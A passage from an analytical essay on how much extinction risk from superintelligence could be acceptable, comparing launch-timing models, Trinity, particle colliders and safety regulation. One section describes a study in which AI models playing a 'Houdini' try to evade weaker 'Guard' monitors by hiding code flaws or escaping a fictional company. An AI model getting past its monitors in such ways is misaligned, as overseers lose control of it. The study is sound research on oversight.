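At the same rate of safety progress, the threshold ranges from about one in 100,000 to nearly 9%, so someone who holds the impersonal view could support almost anything from a near-total ban to a launch within two decades. The longer waits are also hard to take literally, because they assume that research removes a tenth of the remaining risk every year for a lifetime, although the easiest safety problems would presumably be solved first. Slower progress raises the threshold, as the last column shows, because further waiting reduces the risk by less.

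The average risk over a century is also a poor guide to the risk this year. Much of the danger Ord foresaw would come from technology that does not exist yet, and Bostrom expects the background risk to grow as such technology arrives. If so, waiting carries less background risk now than it will later. The rule then favours doing as much safety research as possible before the other dangers get worse.

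Risk estimates also change with events. In *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord judged that the risk from climate change had fallen, because the worst emissions paths now look unlikely and scientists have narrowed the range of likely warming. He saw mixed developments in pandemic risk, since vaccines now arrive much faster but AI could help more people make pathogens. He thought nuclear risk had risen because of Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the prospect of a new arms race, but he knew of no established way that a war fought with current arsenals would kill everyone. Nuclear war may therefore add a great deal to the risk of catastrophe but very little to the risk of extinction.

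### Growth as a way through the dangerous period

If the background risk is substantial, humanity might be safer getting past it quickly. Aschenbrenner argued in 2020 that people may be living in a "time of perils", with technology advanced enough to destroy them but not yet rich enough to be willing to spend much on safety. Faster growth would raise the risk at first but shorten the dangerous period.

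Suppose the next stage of technology carries a 0.2% risk of extinction a year, and humanity needs 50 years to get through it to a safer stage. The total risk is 9.5%. If technology advanced twice as fast, the stage would last 25 years and the total risk would be 4.9%. Stopping halfway would be worst, because the 0.2% annual risk would continue indefinitely.

The argument works only if a safer stage exists. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that if the yearly risk never falls towards zero, catastrophe is eventually certain, so faster growth cannot make it more likely. They hope that richer societies will spend more on safety. This assumes that governments respond sensibly, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that a severe and lasting failure to do so could overturn the result.

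A launch of superintelligence is a different kind of danger, because the risk comes from taking the step and not from living with what already exists. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model of such steps, the yearly risk rises with the speed of development raised to a power, ζ. Faster development also takes less time, so without any policy response the total risk is proportional to

speed^(ζ − 1)

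If ζ is 1, each step carries the same risk at any speed, so going faster doesn't change the total risk. If ζ is 1.5, doubling the speed raises the total risk by 41%, and if it is 0.5, doubling the speed cuts the total by 29%. An AI race in which developers skip tests to beat their rivals probably has a ζ above 1. If all the danger comes from new steps, the safest course is to stop taking them.

The commentary in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) calls the instinct to wait “structurally misguided” because time itself becomes dangerous once there is any risk. But it also quotes the newest version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper, which states that faster growth can increase the risk from new steps.

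Trammell and Aschenbrenner also describe a case in which faster technological progress can make eventual extinction certain. Safety measures improve only with time, however fast dangerous technology advances, and the yearly risk is the danger of the technology divided by (1 + t)^2, where t is time. If the danger grows as the square root of 1 + t, the total risk is finite and humanity has about a 14% chance of surviving forever. If it grows as (1 + t)^1.5, the chance is zero. People who want AI development to slow down worry about this kind of case, because they think alignment research takes time and will not speed up just because AI does. Safety may keep pace better than the model assumes if AI systems end up doing most of the research.

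Governments can also choose which technologies to speed up. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that backing vaccines while discouraging work that helps people engineer pathogens may do more good than speeding up or slowing down all of them. For someone who takes the impersonal view, spending on vaccines and pandemic detection has a second benefit, since a lower background risk makes it worthwhile to wait longer for safer AI.

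### Discounting future welfare

A person who gives less weight to later generations will accept more risk. If nearly all the value comes after a successful launch, the discount rate adds to the background risk in the launch rule. With a background risk of 0.1% and research removing 10% of the launch risk a year, a discount rate of 1% raises the threshold from 0.9% to 9.5%, and a rate of 3% raises it to 23%. Jones found that less discounting could lower the acceptable risk, or raise it if AI could enlarge the population.

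Bostrom wrote that his conclusion could hold with "some degree" of discounting, but the discount rate has to be tiny. At 1% a year, the entire future is worth only about as much as 100 years at today's value, so reducing extinction risk by one percentage point justifies a delay of about one year instead of 10 million.

Discounting future lives at 1% a year implies that one death today is worse than 144 deaths in 500 years. Few people would bury a poison to save one life today if they knew it would leak in 500 years and kill 144 people. Economists have good reason to discount money, because people in the future will probably be richer, but that is no reason to value their lives less. Another common reason for discounting is that humanity may not be around in 500 years. That reason is sound, but the rule already includes this possibility as background risk, so discounting for it would count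 it twice.

### Whether a good future would last

The philosopher David Thorstad challenges the assumption that the future is likely to be long. People who stress existential risk often think the danger this century is very high, perhaps 20%. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), Thorstad argues that such pessimism tends to weaken the case for reducing the risk. If the risk stays at 20% a century and humanity survives this century, it can expect to last about 500 years, counting this one. Cutting this century's risk by one percentage point therefore gains only about five years. If the risk is 1% a century, the same cut gains about 100 years. The gain could reach Bostrom's millions of years only if risk fell sharply after the present period.

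Thorstad doubts that anyone has shown such a fall in risk is coming. Some writers hope that humanity's wisdom will catch up with its power, but Harris writes in *Summary* that nobody has made this argument precisely enough to be convincing. Thorstad also criticizes Aschenbrenner's 2020 model, arguing that technology drives the risk, rather than consumption. Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that their newer model avoids this criticism because it makes risk depend on technology. That is true, but they still have to assume that spending on safety will eventually reduce risk faster than new technology increases it.

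Superintelligence might itself end the dangerous period, and the impersonal argument for ever launching it depends largely on that hope. Bostrom's fuller formula subtracts whatever yearly risk remains after a successful launch. If the launch would only halve a background risk of 0.1%, the threshold falls from 0.9% to about 0.5%. If it would leave the background risk unchanged, the threshold is zero, because the launch would add danger without removing any. Thorstad's doubts therefore reduce the estimated loss from extinction, but they also weaken the main impersonal reason for running the risk. The remaining reason is the chance to make people's lives longer and better while humanity lasts, which the economic and life-expectancy models already include.

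### AI successors

Some people do not think human extinction would end everything valuable. Haggstrom mentions "AI successionists", who favour replacing humans with AIs. *Astronomical Waste* is compatible with this view, since its larger estimate counts simulated minds and it defines existential risk in terms of "Earth-originating intelligent life" rather than humans specifically. If AIs wiped out humanity and then lived happy, worthwhile lives for billions of years, much of the value in Bostrom's calculation would survive.

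The launch rule can account for the value of a future run by the AIs that killed us. Let a be the expected value of that future as a fraction of the value of a good human future. The new threshold is the old one divided by 1 − a. It rises from 0.9% to 1.9% if a is 50%, and to 9.4% if a is 90%.

There is little reason to think a is that high. Nobody knows whether AI systems have experiences, and a future without experiences would contain no welfare. Even if they do, these AIs would have killed everyone against their makers' intentions, so they seem unlikely to fill the galaxy with friendship or pleasure. They might also create minds that suffer. If the expected AI future were as bad as a human one would be good, a would be −1 and the threshold would halve.

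Someone confident that AIs will have rich inner lives could still see no reason to hurry, because people who survived a safer launch could create such minds too. The successor argument is a reason to think a failed launch would be less bad, but not a reason to prefer it to waiting.

### People who may never exist

The most fundamental objection to counting possible people is that they have no claim on anyone. If humanity goes extinct, the people of the year 3000 will never exist, so they can't miss out on anything. This reasoning underlies the person-affecting view. Bostrom adds that almost any policy with large effects on the future also changes which people are born, because it changes which sperm fertilize which eggs. The people born under one policy would not have existed under another, so they can hardly complain that the policy made them worse off.

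If an act were wrong only when it made a particular person worse off, a town might do no wrong by burying waste that leaks in 300 years, because the people it poisons may owe their existence to that choice. Most people would say that the town did wrong, so the welfare of future people seems to matter even when no particular person is worse off. This does not establish that their absence would be a loss. Most people also think a couple does nothing wrong by choosing not to have a happy child, which suggests that creating happy people is optional in a way that sparing people from harm is not.

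But someone can reject any duty to create people and still want humanity to continue. Many people would be appalled if everyone became infertile, even if everyone now alive lived a long and comfortable life.

Someone can give the future some weight without giving it as much as Bostrom did in 2003. Suppose a person considers humanity's whole future as important as very long lives for everyone now alive. Suppose also that the ordinary death rate is 2.5%, the background extinction risk is 0.1%, launching today carries a 50% risk, and research cuts that risk by 10% a year. The best time to launch would then be in about 16 years, at a risk of 9%. If the future counts nine times as much as the people alive now, the wait is about 30 years and the risk is 2%. Bostrom's 19% applies only to someone who gives the future no weight.

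## Comparing with the Trinity test and particle colliders

The models in the last three sections give acceptable extinction risks from about one in 100,000 to more than 90%. People who want a firmer standard often cite the first nuclear test, code-named Trinity, on 16 July 1945. The physicists who did the calculations went ahead because they thought the test could not destroy the world. In the usual story, the physicists agreed to go ahead only if the chance of that was below three in a million, but this figure comes from a single magazine article. Hubinger's estimate for AI is more than 30,000 times higher.

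### The decision before Trinity

In the summer of 1942, a small group of physicists met in Berkeley, California, to study how to build nuclear weapons. One of them, Edward Teller, noticed that an atomic explosion would produce unprecedented heat on Earth. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough will react and release energy. If that energy made the nitrogen in the surrounding air react too, the reaction could spread around the world. The hydrogen in seawater raised a similar worry. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) points out that if Teller was right, a secret German test could have caused the same disaster.

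Robert Oppenheimer, who led the group, travelled to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Meanwhile Hans Bethe, who later ran the theoretical division at Los Alamos, worked through the problem. In a 1991 interview with Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, he recalled finding the reaction "just incredibly unlikely". According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, he also found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculations.

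Teller later assigned another physicist, Emil Konopinski, to the problem. The fullest account of their argument is the report LA-602, which Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller completed in August 1946, 13 months after the test. The physicists probably relied on similar reasoning in 1945, though the report does not prove it.

A nuclear fire can spread only if each newly heated region of air gains energy faster than it loses it. Hot air loses energy mainly through radiation from its electrons, and this radiation escapes because air is transparent. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller compared the gains and losses at different temperatures. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so the three physicists made the assumptions most favorable to ignition that they could justify. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature.

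The margin shrank as the air got hotter. At a little over 100 billion degrees, the losses were only around twice the gains. But Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the report's conclusion that reaching such temperatures would take a bomb with a volume of more than 1,000 cubic metres. The plutonium in the Trinity bomb was about the size of an orange. In an explosion that large, another effect would drain energy from the electrons and stop the reaction.

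Konopinski, Marvin and Teller were less certain at the end of the report. They allowed for a "distant possibility" that air could burn in some more complicated way, and called for further work because their argument was complex and had little experimental support. In October 1945 Teller had told Enrico Fermi, another leading physicist on the project, that the Trinity test in July had been riskier than a hydrogen bomb would be, because they had been extrapolating further from known facts. Teller wanted to build the hydrogen bomb, so he had a motive to exaggerate the difference.

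Fermi is said to have taken bets before the test on whether the bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Bethe told Horgan that Fermi did not believe it would and was trying to relieve the tension. That day, Bethe himself worried that a component he had helped design would fail. James Conant, one of the project's senior administrators, saw the flash last longer than he expected and briefly thought the air had caught fire. His fright shows that people had the possibility in mind, but not that anyone had accepted a known probability of catastrophe.

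### Where "three in a million" came from

The famous number appeared in 1959, 14 years after the test, when the novelist Pearl Buck described a conversation with Compton in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement. In the passage that Inside Science reproduces, she wrote that Compton would have stopped the project if the calculated chance of vaporizing the Earth had exceeded about three in a million, and that it was "slightly less".

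A limit of that size would have meant about 7,000 expected deaths, given a world population of roughly 2.3 billion in 1945. That might have looked tolerable beside a war that killed tens of millions, if one ignored everything about extinction except the expected deaths.

There are good reasons to doubt that anyone applied such a limit. LA-602 calculates a ratio of energy losses to energy gains, which is not a probability. Deriving a probability from it would have required a judgement of how likely the physics was to be wrong by enough to reverse the result, and the report doesn't include one. An honest estimate of something so uncertain would also be very unlikely to fall just below the limit.

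Bethe said that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton. He told Horgan that Compton had never seen his calculations or Konopinski's better ones, and so kept worrying about a danger the theorists had ruled out. Nautilus adds that many quotations in Buck's article repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word, which casts doubt on how much of the interview took place.

Compton's best-known remark in the article does not fit the number either. He said it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. Taken literally, this means he would not accept any chance of extinction, even to avoid a Nazi victory, and Germany had already been defeated two months before the test. Going ahead with the test was consistent with his remark only if he had come to believe that the chance was zero or too small to matter.

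In 1975 Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics, repeated the three-in-a-million figure in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Bethe replied that ignition was "not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". Time reported that he had been more cautious soon after the war, telling a Senate committee that it seemed "extremely unlikely". His denial is strong evidence about the physics, since he did the original calculation, but weaker evidence about the limit Compton had in mind.

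Dudley's article prompted the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, to repeat the work with modern computers and measured reaction rates. *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* (Batzel, 1975) describes a simulated explosion of 375 megatons, about 15,000 times the size of Trinity, in air that reacted far more readily than real air does. The reactions died out after adding less than 2.5% to the bomb's energy. A simulated ocean did not burn either, even when made entirely of heavy water, which contains a form of hydrogen that fuses much more easily. These results show that the physicists of 1945 were right, although they could not have been as confident at the time.

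The number has also changed as people repeated it. Horgan gives it as one in three million, a ninth as large. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) gives three in 100,000, ten times as large, though it calls the story apocryphal. A figure with such a weak source should not serve as a precedent for AI.

### Particle colliders and the survival of the Moon

Physicists had to answer a similar question in public in 1999, when Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes heavy atomic nuclei together at nearly the speed of light. Some people feared that it would create a "strangelet", a hypothetical clump of matter that might convert every nucleus it touched into more of itself until it had consumed the Earth. The physicist Frank Wilczek called this "not plausible", but questions about it spread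 through the media, as *The Black Hole Case* (2009) recounts. The laboratory's director, John Marburger, asked a committee to assemble the arguments about safety, which it did in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*.

The committee and other defenders of the collider pointed to cosmic rays, fast particles from space that have been striking the Moon for billions of years. Many of those collisions are at least as energetic as the ones in a collider. If they could produce a deadly strangelet, the Moon should have been destroyed long ago.

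The comparison is flawed because a cosmic ray hits a stationary target. Any strangelet it made would fly off at high speed and might break apart before it could stop and start growing. In a collider, two beams meet head-on, so a strangelet could be almost at rest. After accounting for this difference, *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, a 1999 paper by Arnon Dar and colleagues, found that the Moon's survival implies only that the risk from five years of RHIC is at most about one in 1,000.

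Dar and colleagues set a much tighter upper limit on the risk by considering collisions between cosmic rays in open space, which could also produce slow strangelets. These strangelets would drift into newly forming stars and destroy them in explosions that astronomers would notice. Astronomers see too few exploding stars for this to happen often, so the risk from RHIC had to be below two in a billion per year.

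These figures are upper bounds, not estimates. If 1,000 lorries have crossed a bridge safely, we cannot conclude from that record alone that the chance of collapse under the next lorry is as low as one in a million. An engineer who inspects the steel may still have good reason to think the chance is far lower than that. The physicists also had theoretical reasons to think dangerous strangelets did not exist, or that RHIC could not make them. But theories of strange matter differed widely on its properties, so the evidence from space mattered.

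In 2004 the physicist Adrian Kent argued in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that the bounds were not small enough given the stakes. The Brookhaven committee's most conservative bound put the risk at no more than one in 100,000, which meant up to 60,000 expected deaths with six billion people alive. No laboratory could get permission for an experiment that it expected to kill 60,000 people. Kent also objected that theoretical physicists and administrators had chosen the criteria for going ahead without involving representatives of the public or experts in risk management.

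In a companion paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent set out to test how robust the safety arguments were. He did not say that RHIC was likely to destroy the Earth. Scientists can reasonably ignore an idea with a 1% chance of being true in everyday research, but when they are trying to rule out a global catastrophe, he wrote, even a one-in-a-million chance of error is "alarmingly high".

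The bounds also had a gap that the original reviewers missed. In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival so far is poor evidence of safety. Even if natural collisions regularly destroyed planets, anyone around to ask the question would be on a planet that had survived. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this by considering when planets formed, and put the risk below one in a trillion per year. Their bound made the collider look safer than the earlier ones had.

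In 2008 people had similar fears about the Large Hadron Collider, or LHC, at the CERN laboratory near Geneva. The main worry was that it would create a tiny black hole that would swallow the Earth. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano answered with a series of arguments, each of which would matter only if the earlier ones failed:

1. Several theories predict that such a black hole would evaporate almost at once.
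2. If it did not evaporate, it would probably keep its electric charge. Charged black holes made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth or other bodies long ago, so the fact that these bodies still exist would show that they are harmless.
3. If it was both stable and neutral, it would either take longer to consume the Earth than the planet will last anyway, or it would grow so fast that cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

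Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was no significant risk but gave no probability. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano later mentioned a chance below 10^-40 at a conference. That is far smaller than the chance of picking one particular atom at random from all the atoms in all living people.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Nobody can be that sure of a scientific argument. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain that a safety report gives the probability of a catastrophe only if its reasoning is sound. The full probability has to include the possibility of a mistake:

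P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion, but readers think there is a one-in-1,000 chance that its argument is seriously flawed, and a one-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. A flawed argument therefore contributes 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million, to the total risk. That total is about 1,000 times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

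A one-in-1,000 chance of a serious flaw is probably optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers if all papers received the scrutiny that those in leading journals get, and many flawed papers are never retracted. The strangelet argument based on exploding stars had about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, which makes a calculated risk of two in a billion hard to trust.

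The Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 is a real example of such an error. American scientists expected an explosion of about five megatons and got 15, because they had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute. Ord notes that they had worked on this calculation longer than on the Trinity calculation, and knew more about the reactions involved. He thinks the chance of a major error in the Trinity calculation should have been below 1%, and doubts that it was. If it was 1%, the total risk would have been below three in a million only if the chance of ignition given an error was below 0.03%, and nobody in 1945 had a good way to estimate that chance.

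The hardest number to justify in this method is the probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. If a physicist makes an arithmetic mistake while proving that a dropped pencil cannot end the world, dropping the pencil is still safe. Ord and colleagues answer that nobody has proposed a way for a pencil to destroy the Earth, so dropping it is no more suspicious than holding on to it. That reply works for pencils but not for colliders, because people had proposed a way for colliders to cause a catastrophe. However, several unlikely things would all have to be true for that to happen, so the remaining risk could be extremely small even if a particular safety paper were wrong.

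In their LHC example, they suppose that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the collider and that the safety argument has a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed. The LHC would then be acceptable only if the chance of disaster, given a flaw, were below 0.15%. They say it would be "overly bold" to assume this without a substantial argument, but they have no substantial argument that the chance is higher. Their method shows that nobody should quote 10^-40 as the probability of disaster, but it does not show that the LHC was too dangerous to run.

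Several independent arguments can reduce the problem, so the series of arguments for the LHC's safety was an improvement. If three arguments each had a 1% chance of being wrong for unrelated reasons, the chance that all three were wrong would be one in a million. But arguments by the same people about the same physics may share a mistake.

An extra one-in-a-million chance makes no practical difference to today's estimates of AI risk, since it would raise 10% to 10.0001%. Correcting for possible errors can also lower a high estimate. If someone's argument implies a 20% risk, but they give the argument a 50% chance of being sound and would otherwise put the risk at 2%, their overall estimate should be 11%.

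The possibility of error will matter much more if an AI company ever claims that its system is very safe. Suppose the company calculates a one-in-a-million risk of extinction, but there is a 1% chance that its argument is seriously flawed, in which case the risk would be 10%. The total risk would be about 0.1%, or 1,000 times what the company claimed. A regulator who would accept only a one-in-a-million risk should never rely on a single calculation like this.

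### The Compton constant

Engels, Max Tegmark and colleagues want to replace personal estimates of AI risk with something closer to the calculations made before the Trinity test. They define a "Compton constant" as the probability that powerful AI will escape human control, which could happen without causing extinction.

Their method tests whether a weaker AI system can supervise a stronger one. They had language models play four games in which one model, the "Houdini", tries to evade oversight and another, the "Guard", tries to stop it. In one game, the Houdini hides a harmful flaw in a computer program and the Guard looks for it. In another, called Wargames, the Houdini plays an AI that is trying to escape from a fictional company. The other two are the party game Mafia and a debate in which the Guard judges who is right.

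They scored each model in each role with the Elo system used to rank chess players, and measured how the scores rose with the model's general ability. They then calculated what would happen if a trusted AI supervised a slightly stronger one, which supervised a stronger one still, and so on up to the most capable system. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. If each of five steps had a 90% chance of success, the chance of all five succeeding would be only 59%.

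When the most capable system was 400 Elo points above the first supervisor, which in chess would let the weaker player win about one game in 11, the best chain of supervision gave these results:

| Game | Oversight succeeds | Oversight fails |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% | 48.3% |
| Mafia | 13.5% | 86.5% |
| Finding hidden flaws in code | 10.0% | 90.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% | 90.6% |

The result for debate is less encouraging than it looks, because a judge who guessed at random would be right half the time. Success rates were even lower when the gaps in ability were larger.

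These failure rates are not estimates of the Compton constant for a real superintelligence, and Engels and colleagues do not claim they are. They told the models to behave deceptively, and an AI that can describe an escape in a role-playing game may be unable to carry one out. Many of the hidden flaws would have been obvious to a human programmer. But a real system might find ways around its supervisors that none of the games allowed. The experiments give better evidence that researchers can measure how supervision changes with ability than that the chance of losing control is 48% or 91%.

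The researchers hope to get better estimates from more realistic tests. They also note that a company may have to take this risk repeatedly. If the risk is taken once a year, with a 1% chance of permanently losing control each time, humanity would have an even chance of keeping control for 69 years, or for less than seven years if the chance is 10%. A single Compton constant is therefore incomplete unless the company also says how often it will take the risk.

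### How far the comparison with AI holds

The table compares the figures from these cases with Hubinger's estimate for AI. The expected deaths assume today's population of 8.2 billion.

| Case | Figure | What it is | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trinity, according to Buck | 3 in a million | Doubtful report of a limit | About 25,000 |
| RHIC, from the Moon's survival | 1 in 1,000 over five years | Upper bound on pessimistic assumptions | At most 8.2 million |
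| RHIC, from exploding stars | 2 in a billion a year | Upper bound | At most 16 a year |
| RHIC, after the 2005 correction | 1 in a trillion a year | Upper bound | Fewer than 0.01 a year |
| LHC, according to Mangano | Below 10^-40 | Spoken remark | Effectively none |
| AI, according to Hubinger | Above 10% in ten years | Personal estimate | More than 820 million |

The AI figure is so much higher partly because no established theory can rule out disaster. The physicists of 1945 understood how hot air loses energy, even though they had not measured every reaction. Later physicists could compare collider collisions with billions of years of natural ones. Nobody can use a law of nature to predict whether a superintelligence will obey its makers, and there are no natural cases to compare it with. The risk may also change a great deal before a launch, because it depends on choices that developers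 have yet to make, such as how they train the system and how long they test it.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) answers the possible objection that AI risk estimates based on judgement should not count beside calculations. It argues that people often have to manage risks using rough probabilities based on expert opinion, because doing nothing is also a choice. It gives the example of the engineers who warned NASA before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, who also lacked large statistical trials. This is a fair reply, although those engineers knew far more about rockets than anyone knows about superintelligence.

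The single Trinity test also largely settled whether an identical bomb would ignite the air. A successful launch of one AI system is much weaker evidence about the next, because greater capability may change how a system behaves. Bomb designers faced a milder version of this problem when they moved to much larger weapons, and their extrapolation for the Castle Bravo test was badly wrong.

Because of wartime secrecy, no outside scientists could check the Trinity calculations. Ord adds that the physicists had a motive to find the bomb safe, since it would help their country. AI researchers argue about extinction in public, so their claims get more scrutiny. But outsiders often cannot examine the most advanced models or the evidence about them, and AI companies have a large financial motive to find their models safe. The people who would bear the risk did not agree to it in either case.

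The benefits also differ, in a way that makes a higher risk from AI easier to defend. The LHC offered knowledge about physics, which few people would consider worth even a small chance of losing the Earth. Superintelligence might prevent most of the 170,000 deaths that occur every day. A three-in-a-million risk of extinction equals about 25,000 expected deaths, roughly the number that occur every three and a half hours. Someone who counted only people alive now, and was confident of those benefits, would have little reason to delay a launch by even a day to avoid that risk. On the impersonal view, avoiding it could justify a longer delay.

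But larger benefits do not by themselves make a 10% risk acceptable, especially if waiting would reduce it. Trinity and the colliders offer no precedent for such a risk, because the people in charge went ahead only after concluding that disaster was impossible or negligible. *Big Bang, Low Bar* describes the claimed probabilities for AI as "very far from tiny". It argues that AI therefore escapes a common objection to worrying about tiny risks, which is that anyone could then block any project by inventing a terrible enough disaster.

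AI developers can learn more from how physicists checked their work than from the numbers they reached. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller chose pessimistic assumptions when they lacked data, and Giddings and Mangano gave further arguments in case the first one failed. Ord suggests two steps that the Manhattan Project could have taken even in secret. One team could have argued as strongly as possible against proceeding, including by arguing that a small remaining risk was still too high. Another group of physicists could have repeated the analysis without seeing the original.

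## Comparing with limits and spending for other deadly risks

The physicists behind Trinity and the colliders went ahead because they thought the danger was negligible. Regulators of factories, reactors and aircraft, by contrast, allow activities that they know will kill some people. Their limits are one check on a proposed tolerance for extinction, and a 10% risk far exceeds them. Another check is how much people will give up to avoid a small chance of death. The result of this second check depends on how people would benefit from AI, which, unlike most regulated activities, might lower everybody's risk of dying.

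### What safety regulators permit

Britain's Health and Safety Executive, or HSE, set out its limits in 2001. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* divides risks into three regions. HSE regards risks in the top region as unacceptable whatever the benefits, barring exceptional reasons. Risks in the bottom region are "broadly acceptable", and HSE would not usually ask for further precautions. In between are risks that people tolerate for the sake of jobs, electricity or some other benefit, provided that whoever runs the activity keeps them as low as reasonably practicable. The boundaries are yearly chances that a particular person dies:

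- **1 in 1,000:** the most that workers should face
- **1 in 10,000:** the most that anyone should impose on the public "in the wider interest of society"
- **1 in a million:** the level below which a risk is broadly acceptable, for workers and public alike

HSE calls these figures guidelines and says the upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000 about one in 15,000 workers in mining and quarrying died on the job, and about one in 21,000 in construction. A workplace that only just met the limit of 1 in 1,000 would have been about 15 times as deadly as the average in mining and quarrying.

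A company whose risk is below the limit must still keep reducing it until the cost of doing more is grossly out of proportion to the benefit. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for major chemical sites and since withdrawn, valued preventing one death at about £1.65 million in 2008. It mentioned a suggestion that a company might have to spend up to ten times the benefit, or £16.5 million per death prevented. By the same logic, an AI developer with a 1% limit could not stop working on safety just because its estimate of the risk had fallen to 0.9%.

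The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets its safety goals relative to risks people already face. For the average person living within a mile of the site boundary, a reactor accident should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of prompt death from all other accidents (Kadak 2008, *Safety Goals*). Running the plant should add no more than 0.1% to the local population's risk of dying of cancer. *Nuclear Reactor Risk Assessment* (What is Nuclear) gives yearly US death rates of 50 per 100,000 for accidents and 200 per 100,000 for cancer, so the goals limit the added risk of death to about 1 in 2 million and 1 in 500,000 a year, respectively. The goals come from a policy statement that influenced the NRC's regulatory decisions but was not a regulation.

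American and European regulators expect each failure that could destroy an airliner to have a probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. They derived this limit from past accident rates. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and roughly a tenth of those came from faults in the aircraft's systems, so one in 10 million per hour was a reasonable target for all system faults together. The regulators divided this target among the roughly 100 potentially catastrophic faults they assumed an airliner had.

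The "one in a billion" figure sometimes quoted as the acceptable chance of a plane crash is the limit for one fault in one aircraft during one hour of flight. For an airliner that flies 3,000 hours a year, this allows a yearly probability of about 3 in a million for each fault, or about 3 in 10,000 for 100 such faults combined. Pilot error and bad weather add to that risk.

Hubinger's estimate of more than a 10% chance of extinction within ten years averages more than 1% a year, which is over 100 times the British limit for the public and over ten times the limit for workers. But a launch is a one-time risk, so a lifetime total may be a fairer comparison. The maximum public risk adds up to a 0.8% chance of death over 80 years, and the maximum worker risk adds up to 3.9% over 40 years. On the most generous reading, the public limit might allow a one-time risk of just under 1%. However, HSE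 wrote that limit for the risk of one person dying while nearly everyone else survives.

### Voluntary and imposed risks

HSE allows workers to face ten times as much risk as the public. In a 1969 article in *Science*, the American engineer Chauncey Starr argued that people apply a far larger ratio between risks they choose and risks imposed on them. He compared the deaths per hour from various activities with rough estimates of their monetary benefits, and concluded that, for the same benefit, the public accepts about 1,000 times as much risk from chosen activities, such as skiing, as from imposed ones, such as electricity generation. He also concluded that the acceptable risk rises with roughly the cube of the benefit, so people would accept eight times the risk for twice the benefit. Starr's first conclusion implies that people would accept relatively little risk from superintelligence,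 because hardly anyone has chosen it, but his second implies that they would accept much more, because its benefits could be so large.

Neither rule has held up well. Starr assumed that people have accepted the risks they live with, but they may not know about those risks or have any way to avoid them. In 1975 Otway and Cohen reworked Starr's data and found that the results depended heavily on the method of analysis. In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked people directly about 30 activities and technologies. Their respondents thought many existing risks were too high, which undermines Starr's assumption. They would tolerate more risk for a greater benefit and less if the risk was imposed on them, but they were also stricter about risks that seemed unfamiliar or beyond their control. Slovic's later work found that how risky a technology seems to people depends heavily on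 dread, including dread of a disaster that kills many at once.

So when people seem to dislike a risk because it is imposed, some of what they dislike is other qualities that imposed risks often have. Superintelligence has nearly all of these qualities, so people have understandable reasons to want a stricter limit for it than for skiing. Starr's factor of 1,000 is too unreliable to use for deciding how much stricter that limit should be.

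### Individual risk and the risk of many deaths at once

Individual risk is the chance that a particular person dies, while societal risk describes how often accidents kill a given number of people. If 1,000 workshops have one worker each, and every worker has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying each year, the average toll is one death a year. A factory with 1,000 workers and a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of an explosion that kills them all has the same average toll, and each worker faces the same risk. But the workshops lose about one worker every year, while the factory will probably run for centuries without a death before an explosion kills all 1,000.

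HSE has a separate criterion for accidents that could kill many people at once. It proposes to treat the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people at a single industrial site as intolerable if the probability exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from the industrial installations on Canvey Island, in the Thames estuary. Parliament discussed reports on the danger there, and after improvements, ministers decided that it was only just tolerable.

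Other limits have had much less public scrutiny. FAS's *Acceptable Nuclear Risks* describes a 1957 report by Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, on the acceptable probability of an accidental nuclear explosion. The writer Eric Schlosser obtained the report decades later through a freedom of information request.

The chemical-site guidance extends HSE's criterion to larger accidents in strict proportion, so an accident that would kill twice as many people may be only half as likely. Fifty deaths at 1 in 5,000 a year is an average of 0.01 deaths a year. The highest tolerable yearly probability of an accident that kills N people is then

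0.01/N

The limit is 1 in 100,000 a year for an event that kills 1,000 people, and about 1 in 820 billion a year for one that kills all 8.2 billion.

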